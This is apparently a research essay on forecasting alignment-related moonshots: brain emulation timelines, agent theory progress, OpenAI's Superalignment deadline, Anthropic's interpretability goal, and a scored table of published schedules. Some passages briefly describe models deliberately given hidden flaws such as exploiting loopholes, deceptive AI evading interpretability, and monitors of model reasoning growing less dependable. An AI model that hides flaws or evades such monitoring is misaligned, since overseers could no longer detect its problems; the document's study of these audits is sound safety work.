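Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, but the connections between them strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new connections form over days or weeks. Most current brain models keep these connections fixed. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan, one participant recalled Dalrymple comparing an emulation with fixed connections to H.M., a patient who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery.

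Dalrymple argued that a brain emulation mainly needs to capture membranes and synapses and can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. He reasoned that people react too fast for signals to travel far by the slow spread of chemicals, so the signals must be electrical except where they cross the tiny gaps between neurons. A reader objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes, which is long enough for slower changes to matter. This objection is serious for alignment, because an emulated researcher who forgets each day's work could contribute little to a long project.

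The learning rules are hard to find because researchers need to see the same connection before and after it changes. Methods that can map every connection destroy the brain, so they capture only one moment. Researchers can observe living tissue repeatedly, but only in small areas. They can also study neurons in a dish, though these may not change as they would in an animal that is exploring, sleeping or afraid.

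Small errors in the rules can also pass every short test. Suppose an error strengthens each connection in an emulation by an extra 1% a day. After an hour, the connections are about 0.04% too strong, which is too little to notice. After 100 days, they are 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as strong as they should be. To catch the error, researchers would have to run the emulation through months of experience and compare it with animals that had the same experience.

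More equipment can't shorten such tests much, but it could shorten a brain scan. Dalrymple calculated that scanning a human brain, expanded to 11 times its size in each dimension, would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds on a single microscope. To meet his chosen deadline of ten years, a project would need about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Spending twice as much on microscopes could cut the time to five years.

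Finding the learning rules is different if each experiment depends on the last. Suppose each round takes six months, because neurons have to grow, learn and then be examined, and a team needs 20 rounds. The work then takes ten years, however many microscopes the team has. More equipment might reduce the number of rounds by letting the team test more ideas in each one, but it couldn't shorten a round.

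The problem may be smaller than it looks if many animals share the same rules, because researchers could work them out once in flies or fish and then adapt them to mice and people. Schons recommends studying learning in small animals first, and he considers changes in wiring a necessary part of any emulation. His dates for mice and humans therefore assume that someone finds good enough rules in time.

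### Forecasts for human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the field's first detailed roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*. They distinguished many levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from simple firing neurons down to individual molecules. A date forecast for one level can be decades too early for another.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates a probability distribution for when brain emulation will arrive. It runs a simulation many times, each time drawing random values for unknowns such as the computing power required, the funding available and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the results as a 10% chance before 2040, 25% by 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074. Another summary gives the median as 2064, possibly because it used a different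 version of the paper.

These probabilities all assume that emulation arrives eventually. If there were an 80% chance of that, the overall probability would be 40% by 2059 and 60% by 2074, which moves the P50 to about 2066. Hanson mainly objected that Sandberg's forecast had computing costs level off too early. That objection matters less now, because emulation researchers lack biological data more than computing power.

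Zanichelli and colleagues recommend an order of work, with small animals first. Schons, who led their project, attached dates to it in his essay.

| Forecast | Goal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009 | Human brain | 2019, missed |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Worm | 2013 or 2014, missed |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain, if ever | 2059 (P50) |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | A particular person, with unlimited funding | Possibly before 2040 |
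| Schons, 2026 | Fly or larval fish | 2029 to 2034 |
| Schons, 2026 | Mouse | 2030s |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human brain | Late 2040s |

Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome was more optimistic still. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and suggested that a team could scan one within a year for less than $100 million. Dalrymple, who spoke at the same workshop, later estimated that the microscopes alone would cost more than a thousand times as much. They had different methods in mind, but such a large gap shows how little the field agrees on even the most predictable of the three tasks.

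Schons calls his budgets and dates for emulating mouse and human brains optimistic, and they depend on succeeding with a small brain first. He says the mouse could take ten years longer than he estimates and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. His cost estimates, about $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human, could also be ten times too low.

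Schons's late-2040s date is close to 2047, the year by which Sandberg's simulation gave a 25% chance of emulation. The match is only weak support, since Sandberg advised on the 2025 report and both men draw on the same small field. Still, it suggests treating the late 2040s as an early date rather than one with an even chance of being met. A P50 in the 2060s fits both Sandberg's distribution and the lower end of Schons's allowance for delay, provided emulation is probably feasible at all. The date should be later for emulating a particular person with working memory, because Schons's estimate covers only a generic brain.

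The first test of this schedule is whether any team has a well-validated emulation of a fly or fish brain by 2034. If none does, the program will have missed its easiest goal, and forecasters should move the mouse and human dates back by more than the delay so far. A success would be most informative if the model also learned as the animal does, because a model with fixed connections would not test the slowest part of emulating a human brain.

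## Agent theory programs: estimating when an unsolved theoretical question will be answered

Agent theorists often can't list their tasks the way a brain emulation team can, because they haven't yet stated some of their questions precisely. A forecaster therefore has no list of steps to add up, and nobody knows how many questions remain.

John Wentworth, a researcher who reports on his progress each year, describes the field as "fundamentally confused" in *The Plan* (2021). He means that researchers don't know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts. Engineers who launch satellites know these things. Agent theorists can't yet say whether a bacterium is an agent, or how to decide.

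Stating a question can take longer than answering it. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth imagines a test that could examine a simulated world and find anything that copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies won't match atom for atom, so someone has to define when one thing counts as a copy of another. Wentworth thinks that definition is about 80% of the problem, so by his estimate a schedule that started with the proof would leave out most of the work.

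### What MIRI reported

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private, and set out to hire about ten more researchers, a target it nearly met. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress", although the concrete results had disappointed its leaders.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If people at the center of a project can go from "steady progress" to "largely failed" in a year, outsiders should give little weight to insiders' sense of being on track.

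The failed project was an attempt to find a new basis for building AI that didn't rely on ordinary machine learning. MIRI continued its older theoretical work alongside it, so the statement isn't a judgment of agent foundations. The project is still a useful comparison because similar people were doing research with no known list of steps.

MIRI's experience doesn't show how long such research takes. Soares said that MIRI lost hope partly because the work was too slow for the time he thought remained before human-level AI. If he had expected human-level AI later, the team might have continued. A forecaster can record only that about four years of work didn't succeed.

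MIRI later became more pessimistic about the whole field. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI then prioritized policy and public communication over research. Bourgon's judgment is about whether the theory will arrive before dangerous AI, so we can't infer from it when he expects either. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 5 years and the theory in 15 could agree with him, and so could someone who expects them in 20 and 100 years.

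MIRI's researchers did produce results in these years. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and Emmy has no such boundary. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses another of her problems, that the true world may not be among the possibilities she can consider. Both are new frameworks, and it is hard to say what fraction of a finished theory they are.

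### Wentworth's plan, year by year

Wentworth has published something closer to a schedule. In 2021 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in 10 to 15 years, and he gave his plan a better than 50% chance of working before AGI arrived.

Wentworth wrote in his 2022 update that his private gut estimate had been 8 years, with about 3 for the core theory and 5 for making it work in practice. He had expected things to go worse than that, so his public odds already allowed for the planning fallacy.

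| End of | Date or probability | Progress he reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% chance of success before AGI; a shared set of questions and tools in about 5 years | Theorems about abstraction; hoped for efficient algorithms by mid-2022 |
| 2022 | 7 of the 8 years left | Theory ahead of expectations, practice slightly behind; no efficient algorithms |
| 2023 | No new date | A framework called natural latents |
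| 2024 | Below 50% chance of a good outcome | Had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on questions and tools |
| 2025 | No new date or odds | Looking for the next step, which was "wide open" |

The main result is natural latents, which are part of Wentworth's attempt to explain why different minds would form the same concepts. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times. An observer can estimate how bent it is from the first 1,000 flips or from the last 1,000. Once the observer knows the bend, the first half no longer helps predict the second. The bend is a natural latent because it can be estimated from many parts of the data and accounts for everything those parts have in common. The temperature of a gas is similar.

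If all kinds of minds tend to use such summaries, researchers might be able to match an AI system's internal concepts to human ones. Wentworth's earlier mathematics required infinitely large systems and worked poorly with approximations, and natural latents fixed both problems. This was progress on a stated difficulty, though it had no target date.

Wentworth's 2025 update describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem. The theory helps identify which information matters, but doesn't explain how best to represent it or how to find the laws that govern it. A commenter doubted that natural latents were much progress, and accused Wentworth of jumping to a general theory from a few examples. The dispute matters for estimating the schedule, because one person may think the theory is a third done while the other thinks it has hardly begun.

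Wentworth expected the core theory to take 3 years, which would have meant finishing in late 2024. By the end of 2025 he had spent 4 years and was still looking for the next piece, so the overrun ratio is at least 1.3. The comparison is rough because he expected theory and practice to overlap.

In 2022 he judged that he was on schedule or slightly ahead, although he had missed the one result with a near-term date. He said that he had spent much of the year on conferences and training, and that theory had gone well. But theory was the hardest part for outsiders to check. The practical side remained difficult. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents. It didn't work well, and they learned little from it.

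Wentworth had expected to move faster than MIRI because he thought MIRI had been asking slightly wrong questions. For example, MIRI had studied agents that copy themselves by asking how one proof system could prove things about its successor, whereas he would have started from evolution. He may be right, but the people who started MIRI's 2017 project also had reasons to expect their new approach to work.

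### Kosoy, Christiano and the number of independent attempts

Kosoy runs a separate program, the learning-theoretic agenda. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, it aims to formalize general intelligence and value alignment with tools from the theory of computation and learning. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists the key problems, the insights so far and the directions she knows for solving them. Outsiders can use this list to check which problems she has solved since, which is a better measure of progress than an impression of how fast the work is going. But the list isn't a schedule, because a known direction may turn out to be a dead end.

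Several programs would improve the odds if they were independent. Suppose three each had a 3% chance of success every year. The chance of at least one success in a given year would be 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, and the median wait would be less than 8 years. If all three depended on the same missing idea, the chance would stay at 3% and the median wait would be 23 years.

Wentworth wrote in 2022 that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to work on alignment theory, had converged on roughly the same problem, which was how to connect an AI's internal concepts with things in the world. He took this as a sign that the field was maturing. It also suggests that their work overlaps a lot, which is a reason for forecasters not to count the three as independent chances of an answer.

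### How long named conjectures stay open

With no steps to add up, a forecaster can instead ask how often people solve open questions. Mathematics has the best records, because they usually show when mathematicians posed a conjecture and when they proved or refuted it.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, which gives an average wait of 100 years.

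They included the open conjectures because leaving them out makes mathematics look faster than it is. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* had used 18 problems, all of them solved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation in its table of proved conjectures. Four of the conjectures listed took 8, 24, 60 and 78 years to prove, but the table can't include one that has been open for 150 years.

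Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, also used conjectures from Wikipedia. She applied a method from medical statistics that counts each open conjecture as having lasted at least until now. She estimated that half of the conjectures would still be open after 117 years, a much longer half-life than Hisano and Sornette's estimate of 69 years. Both studies used Wikipedia, so their rough agreement that the wait is long is not independent confirmation.

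Both samples have serious gaps. Hisano and Sornette suspected that the list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few years or decades, since a problem often becomes famous by resisting proof. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would bias the sample in the other direction.

Hisano and Sornette also found that curves with quite different shapes fitted about as well as the constant rate. One of them, a log-normal distribution, has a median of 67 years, close to the constant rate's 69, but a P80 of 183 years, compared with 160. The data can therefore support a rough estimate of the median but provide little information about the slowest cases.

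### What a constant rate implies

If the chance of a solution is r each year, the chance that a question is still open after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The median wait is the n for which this equals one half:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r).

For r = 1%, this is 69 years, compared with an average of 100.

| Yearly chance | Median wait (P50) | P80 | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
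| 0.6% (Bergal's half-life) | 117 years | 272 years | 6% | 16% |
| 1% (Hisano and Sornette) | 69 years | 160 years | 10% | 26% |
| 3% | 23 years | 53 years | 26% | 60% |

Tripling the yearly chance that a question is answered cuts the median wait by two-thirds. If one forecaster puts that chance at 1% and another puts it at 3%, their median estimates will differ by 46 years, and it would take decades of tracking many questions to show which of them was right.

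After one year, Wentworth reduced his estimate from 8 years to 7, as one would with a schedule. Under a constant rate, a year without a solution leaves the expected wait unchanged. Real research is probably somewhere in between, because partial results can bring an answer closer, but a year without partial results should not shorten the estimate of the remaining time.

When using the model, it is easy to forget to count only the years that remain. Hisano and Sornette put the chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024 at 41%. The problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, dates from 1971, and a 1% yearly rate gives 41% over the full 53 years. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11%. The problem was still unsolved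 in 2024.

A program may also need several answers. Suppose it needs three, each with a 3% chance of being found in any given year. If researchers can work on all three questions at once, the median wait for all three answers is 52 years. If each question makes sense only after someone has answered the one before, the median wait is 89 years.

### Whether more researchers would help

Hiring three times as many researchers would raise the rate from 1% to 3%, and save 46 years, if the rate rose in proportion to the number of researchers. There are reasons to expect a smaller increase. People working on the same question often try the same ideas. Wentworth believes that most useful work in his area depends on understanding abstraction first, and he could name only two substantial parts that others could do in parallel. New people also take time to become useful. He estimated that a good training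 program saves participants at least three years that they would otherwise spend getting past the same few bad ideas.

If the rate rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, reaching 3% takes nine times as many people. That is still possible in such a small field. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time, so growing from 5 to 45 would be enough.

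The first few people added may help more than this suggests. Wentworth estimated in 2024 that working with Lorell had roughly tripled his productivity, and that they needed another three- or fourfold increase to be on track. A good collaborator may contribute far more than the twentieth hire, though such self-assessments are hard to check.

The history of mathematics may not show whether conjectures are solved sooner when there are more mathematicians per conjecture. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the number of mathematicians also grew at that rate, the number per conjecture has hardly changed. Kang and colleagues argue that knowledge has grown only linearly while the number of scientists has grown much faster, which suggests diminishing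 returns. Past rates may also underestimate future rates, because AI systems now solve some open problems. Stuff's *New age of mathematics may be dawning thanks to AI* (2026) reports that these include the unit distance problem, open since 1946.

### Are famous conjectures the wrong comparison?

An agent theorist could object that Wikipedia's conjectures are famous because generations of mathematicians failed to prove them. Questions about agents are new, few people have tried them, and some may be easy. For example, MIRI asked in its 2014 research agenda how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues published a method, logical induction, in 2016.

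The objection is fair, and it supports a rate well above 1% for a new, clearly stated question. But mathematicians already agree on what would count as an answer to a conjecture, and many questions about agents lack that agreement. Logical induction quickly reached the milestone of a theorem but not that of a practical algorithm, because it needs far too much computing to use directly.

New theories may be a closer match to agent theory than single conjectures are, because their inventors had to find the right definitions as well as the proofs. Wentworth names information theory as a very good example of the kind of mathematics he wants. The table shows three well-known cases.

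| Theory | Question posed | Theory published | Practical milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability: what any procedure can calculate | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann | 1936, Church and Turing (8 years) | 1948, first stored-program computer (12 more) |
| Information theory: how much data a noisy channel can transmit | 1928, Hartley's measure of information | 1948, Shannon (20 years) | 1993, codes that nearly reach Shannon's limit (45 more) |
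| Public-key cryptography: how strangers can communicate secretly | 1974, Merkle | 1976, Diffie and Hellman (2 years) | 1995, encryption in web browsers (19 more) |

The theories took 2 to 20 years, much less time than a famous conjecture typically takes. In all three cases, reaching the practical milestone took longer than finding the theory. Wentworth also expected practice to take longer, allowing 3 years for theory and 5 for practice, but the three cases took 20, 21 and 65 years in total. A different milestone would change these figures. Engineers had simple error-correcting codes by 1950, for example, long before they approached Shannon's limit.

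All of these examples are also successes, and people chose their starting dates with hindsight. Hilbert and Ackermann's question looks like the beginning of computability because Church and Turing answered it. In the 17th century, Leibniz hoped for a mechanical way to settle arguments, and counting from him would make the wait more than 250 years.

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose in both animals and machines as behavior guided by feedback. Their work helped start cybernetics, which contributed a great deal to engineering but never produced an agreed theory of what an agent is. Counted from 1943, the question has been open for 83 years. Today's researchers may reasonably say that they are asking a different and better question, as Wentworth does when he compares his work with MIRI's. But a forecaster who counts only from the latest formulation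 leaves the earlier failures out of the estimate.

If the estimate also counted three comparable efforts that failed, alongside the three in the table, only half of the six would ever reach practical use. The P50 would be 65 years, the time information theory took, and there would be no P80.

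## Deadlines set by AI laboratories, and a tally of the published schedules

AI companies have also set deadlines for parts of alignment. They have far more money and computing power than brain emulation labs or agent theorists, so a shortage of resources should delay them less, but researchers in the best-known case still complained mainly about a lack of resources.

### Superalignment: four years to solve the problem

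In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years, or by July 2027. The company called this "incredibly ambitious" and said that success wasn't guaranteed, but that it was optimistic. It also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

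The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train such a system, the team needed a way to judge work that is too hard for people to evaluate, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The team would then search the trained system for bad behavior, and test its own methods by checking whether they caught deliberately misaligned models. None of these steps had its own date, so outsiders could check progress only against the final deadline.

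OpenAI said in a footnote that "solved" meant having evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community, so the company would not be the only judge. The announcement didn't explain why the work should take four years. It said superintelligence could arrive this decade, so OpenAI may have chosen the date to meet that deadline rather than by estimating how long the work would take.

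OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and the company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the work, who said that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

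According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. In passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the magazine also reported that when Leike complained, OpenAI's chief technology officer told him the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed the company was saving its better chips for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Most of the magazine's sources are anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

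Sutskever's absence may also have held the team back. He had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse because the team had lost its most influential advocate, while one said the shortage had existed from the start. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But it worked for only ten months and was short of resources, so its record can't show whether four years with full resources would have been enough.

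### What replaced it

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models under development more than theorizing about future ones. OpenAI still had an alignment team, and *Announcing*, a post by one of its members, introduced the team's research blog. A separate seven-person "mission alignment" team promoted OpenAI's stated mission. That team wasn't Superalignment's successor, so its closure, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, is not a second failure of the same program.

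By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). He plans to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, which closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan. OpenAI hopes to have that researcher by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment was supposed to have solved the whole problem. If the new system solved alignment on its first day, the work would have taken about 4.7 years from July 2023 instead of the planned 4, an overrun ratio of 1.2. Another method could succeed sooner, but Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalize, at least without help from more powerful AI.

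Outsiders may now find it easier to judge any claim of success. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organizations evaluate the alignment of its models. Such reports could supply some of the evidence the 2023 footnote required.

### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability research studies an AI model's internal workings instead of only its behavior. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also forecast an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, and would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035.

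Quoting only 2027 makes Amodei sound more confident than he was. He called 2027 a goal and spoke of betting only on the later date, which also had a harder milestone. The goal may partly reflect when he thought people would need the result, because he expected that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

He reported real progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3%. That figure is weak evidence about the date, since the genome project did most of its sequencing near the end. But the genome laboratories already had a working method, whereas interpretability researchers still have to work out how the features combine and how to use them to find problems.

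Anthropic has run a small version of the necessary test. One team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. To show that such tools detect "most" problems, researchers would have to repeat this with many kinds of flaw, then count the flaws that teams find only with the tools, as well as the false alarms. Even then, the test would cover only the flaws that researchers had thought to plant.

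*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post by a researcher who used to hold the view it criticizes, argues that interpretability won't be reliable enough to serve as a safeguard on its own. The researcher recommends using it alongside other methods, such as situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions. The post originally attacked the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but the researcher later added a note conceding that Amodei's essay doesn't quite make that claim. The disagreement is mainly about how reliable the tools can become. If the researcher is right, a program could produce very useful tools and still miss Anthropic's goal.

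The goal is not yet due, although "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. Pachocki, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that researchers can find small mechanisms inside AI systems but can't fully describe how a whole system behaves. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the reasoning its models write out, and its evaluations suggest that this is becoming less dependable. He hopes to combine that method with monitors that read the network's internals, which is closer to the researcher's mixed approach than to a single scan. His account doesn't measure Anthropic's progress, but it suggests that the whole field was still far from a dependable scan little more than a year before the end of 2027.

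### A date that OpenAI met

OpenAI has met one of its research deadlines. Altman predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements".

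OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows for a lot of human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it from the published figures.

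The deadline was also easier to meet than those for alignment. It was only 11 months away, and OpenAI could meet it by improving coding agents that it already sold. The company controlled the budget, the definition of the goal and the test. Researchers can often check whether a program runs, but there is no agreed test of whether an AI much smarter than people is aligned. Pachocki also says that current methods improve abilities faster when those abilities are easy to measure.

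### The published schedules, scored

The table applies the same rules to the laboratories and to the programs for provable safety, brain emulation and agent theory.

- **Met:** someone reached the stated milestone by the date.
- **Missed:** the date passed and nobody had reached the milestone, even if the forecaster had already left the project.
- **Goal changed:** the team replaced the milestone with a different one.
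- **Abandoned:** the forecaster or team gave up before the date.
- **Not yet due:** the date hasn't passed by December 2026.

A date range counts as missed only after its last year. The table leaves out estimates with no calendar date and dates that apply only to brain maps. It also leaves out MIRI's 2017 project, because it had no published date. A dash means no date is on record.

| Forecaster, year | Milestone and date | Stated confidence | Conditions | Outcome |
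|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Core alignment problem solved, July 2027 | Optimistic, no guarantee | 20% of computing power | Abandoned |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research intern, September 2026 | – | – | Met, by its own measurements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated AI researcher, March 2028 | – | May pause for safety | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Interpretability detects most problems, 2027 | A goal | – | Not yet due |
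| Amodei, 2025 | "MRI for AI", 2030 to 2035 | Strong bet | Current trajectory | Not yet due |
| Hales, 2003 | Computer-checked sphere-packing proof, about 2023 | Estimate | – | Met in 2014 |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | Early research projects, September 2023 | Fastest case | – | Missed |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | Projects inside AI companies, December 2023 | Fastest case | Companies cooperate | Goal changed |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | Joint investment by AI companies, 2025 | Fastest case | Companies agree | Missed |
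| Dalrymple, 2023 | International consortium, 2029 | Latest useful date | Governments agree | Not yet due |
| ARIA, 2024 | AI for modelling and proofs, 2027 | – | A suitable team | Abandoned |
| ARIA, 2024 | Demonstration on a physical system, 2027 | A goal | – | Goal changed |
| ARIA, 2026 | Verified security software, November 2027 | A goal | – | Not yet due |
| Markram, 2009 | Human brain, 2019 | – | – | Missed |
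| Dalrymple, 2011 | Worm, June 2014 | 76% | – | Missed |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Worm, start of 2020 | 99.8% | – | Missed |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain, 2059 | 50% | Emulation is possible | Not yet due |
| McIntyre, 2023 | Human brain, 2028 | A possibility | – | Not yet due |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | A particular person, 2040 | A possibility | Unlimited funding | Not yet due |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or larval fish, 2034 | – | Funding | Not yet due |
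| Schons, 2026 | Mouse, 2030s | Optimistic | Small brain first | Not yet due |
| Schons, 2026 | Human brain, late 2040s | Optimistic | Small brain first | Not yet due |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Efficient algorithms, mid-2022 | A hope | – | Missed |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Core theory, end of 2024 | Gut estimate | – | Missed |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Shared questions and tools, about 2026 | – | The field agrees | Abandoned |
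| Wentworth, 2021 | Theory working in practice, end of 2029 | Gut estimate | – | Not yet due |

Of the 26 dates, 12 are not yet due. Of the other 14, forecasters met two, missed seven, changed the goal for two and gave up on three.

### How much the misses prove

In the two successes, Hales began with a proof that experts already believed, and OpenAI improved a product it already had. Neither required the kind of discovery that a moonshot needs, and nobody in the table has yet met a date for a result that depended on new science.

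That is less damning than it sounds, because only three people account for the seven misses, and four of the seven misses are Dalrymple's. He has published more dates than anyone else in the table, sometimes with exact odds, so he has had more chances to be proven wrong than researchers who rarely or never name a date.

Three forecasters are too few to establish a failure rate. If 63% of such forecasters met their dates, the chance of three independent ones all missing would be 0.37³, or about 5%. The record therefore can't rule out that half of moonshot schedules are accurate, though it contains no successes to support that view.

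Dalrymple's two missed dates from 2023 were for the fastest case, which planners should expect to miss most of the time. His failed 99.8% forecast for the worm is much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because forecasts made with that much confidence should be wrong only once in 500 times.

The table can't give an average overrun either. Only the two successes have final ratios, 0.58 for Hales (if he meant calendar years) and about 1 for the research intern, and averaging them would suggest that difficult research finishes early. The unfinished projects have only minimum ratios, such as 1.3 for Wentworth's core theory and 1.7 for Markram's human brain, and the goals that changed have no ratio.

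### Why the dates slipped

Slow research is the clearest cause in four of the 12 cases that went wrong: Markram's brain, the early projects in Dalrymple's roadmap, and Wentworth's algorithms and core theory. Two more cases involve the worm, where it is hard to separate the difficulty of the science from the lack of money and people. Three milestones depended on cooperation from AI companies or other researchers, which the forecaster couldn't control.

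A changed view of AI progress explains both of ARIA's cases. Dalrymple told ARIA he wanted the programme to make a difference sooner and had chosen software partly because researchers get feedback on it faster. The physical demonstration might have been on schedule when ARIA dropped it.

Superalignment is the only case in which a shortage of promised resources seems to have been the main problem. OpenAI set the deadline, promised the computing power and decided how much to provide, so the shortage doesn't excuse the forecast as a cut by an outside funder might. Anyone judging the schedule in 2023 should have allowed for the chance that the company would change its priorities.

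A forecaster can still use a program that stopped early by recording how long it ran without finishing, much as Bergal did with open conjectures. Superalignment would count as ten months without a solution. But this method assumes that programs stop for reasons unrelated to how the research is going. Leaders are more likely to cut a struggling program, so the programs that stopped would probably have taken longer than the ones that continued.

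## Whether help from AI shortens these programs

Most of the projects compared so far ran without much help from AI. By late 2026 AI systems could prove open conjectures within hours and greatly reduce the human work of tracing neurons, so estimates based on those projects may be too long for future moonshots. How much time AI saves depends more on how much of a program consists of such tasks than on how fast AI does them.

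### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If AI makes a share p of the work go s times faster,

new duration = old duration × (1 − p + p / s).

Suppose a program would take 20 years, and AI speeds up 60% of the work 20-fold. That 60% would shrink from 12 years to 0.6, the other 8 years would not change, and the program would take 8.6 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the program would still take 8 years.

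| Share that AI can speed up | Duration if 20 times faster | Duration if instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3 years | 14 years |
| 60% | 8.6 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 2.9 years | 2 years |

In the 60% case, replacing an AI that speeds up work 20-fold with an infinitely fast one saves about seven months, while halving the time for the slow steps saves four years. A funder therefore learns more by asking which steps will remain slow than how capable the AI will be.

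The shares must be of calendar time, not labor, because a task that occupies a thousand people may not delay a program if it runs alongside a slower one. Help may also arrive late. If the AI in the example appears after five years, and the slow and fast work are evenly mixed, the program takes about 11.5 years instead of 8.6.

The law assumes that the list of steps stays the same, which may be wrong. AI could find a way around a slow step, or it could produce so many results that checking them becomes a new slow step.

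### Proofs in hours, checks in months

Provable safety seems best suited to help from AI, because a small program can check a proof however the AI found it. An AI system can fail thousands of times at no risk and only needs to succeed once.

AI provers have improved quickly. *miniF2F* is a set of mathematical problems, largely from high-school competitions, written so that a computer can check the proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that a small prover, working with a larger general model, solved a cumulative 90.2% of the validation problems over the course of training. One version of the prover solved about 59% of the benchmark problems when given a single attempt at each.

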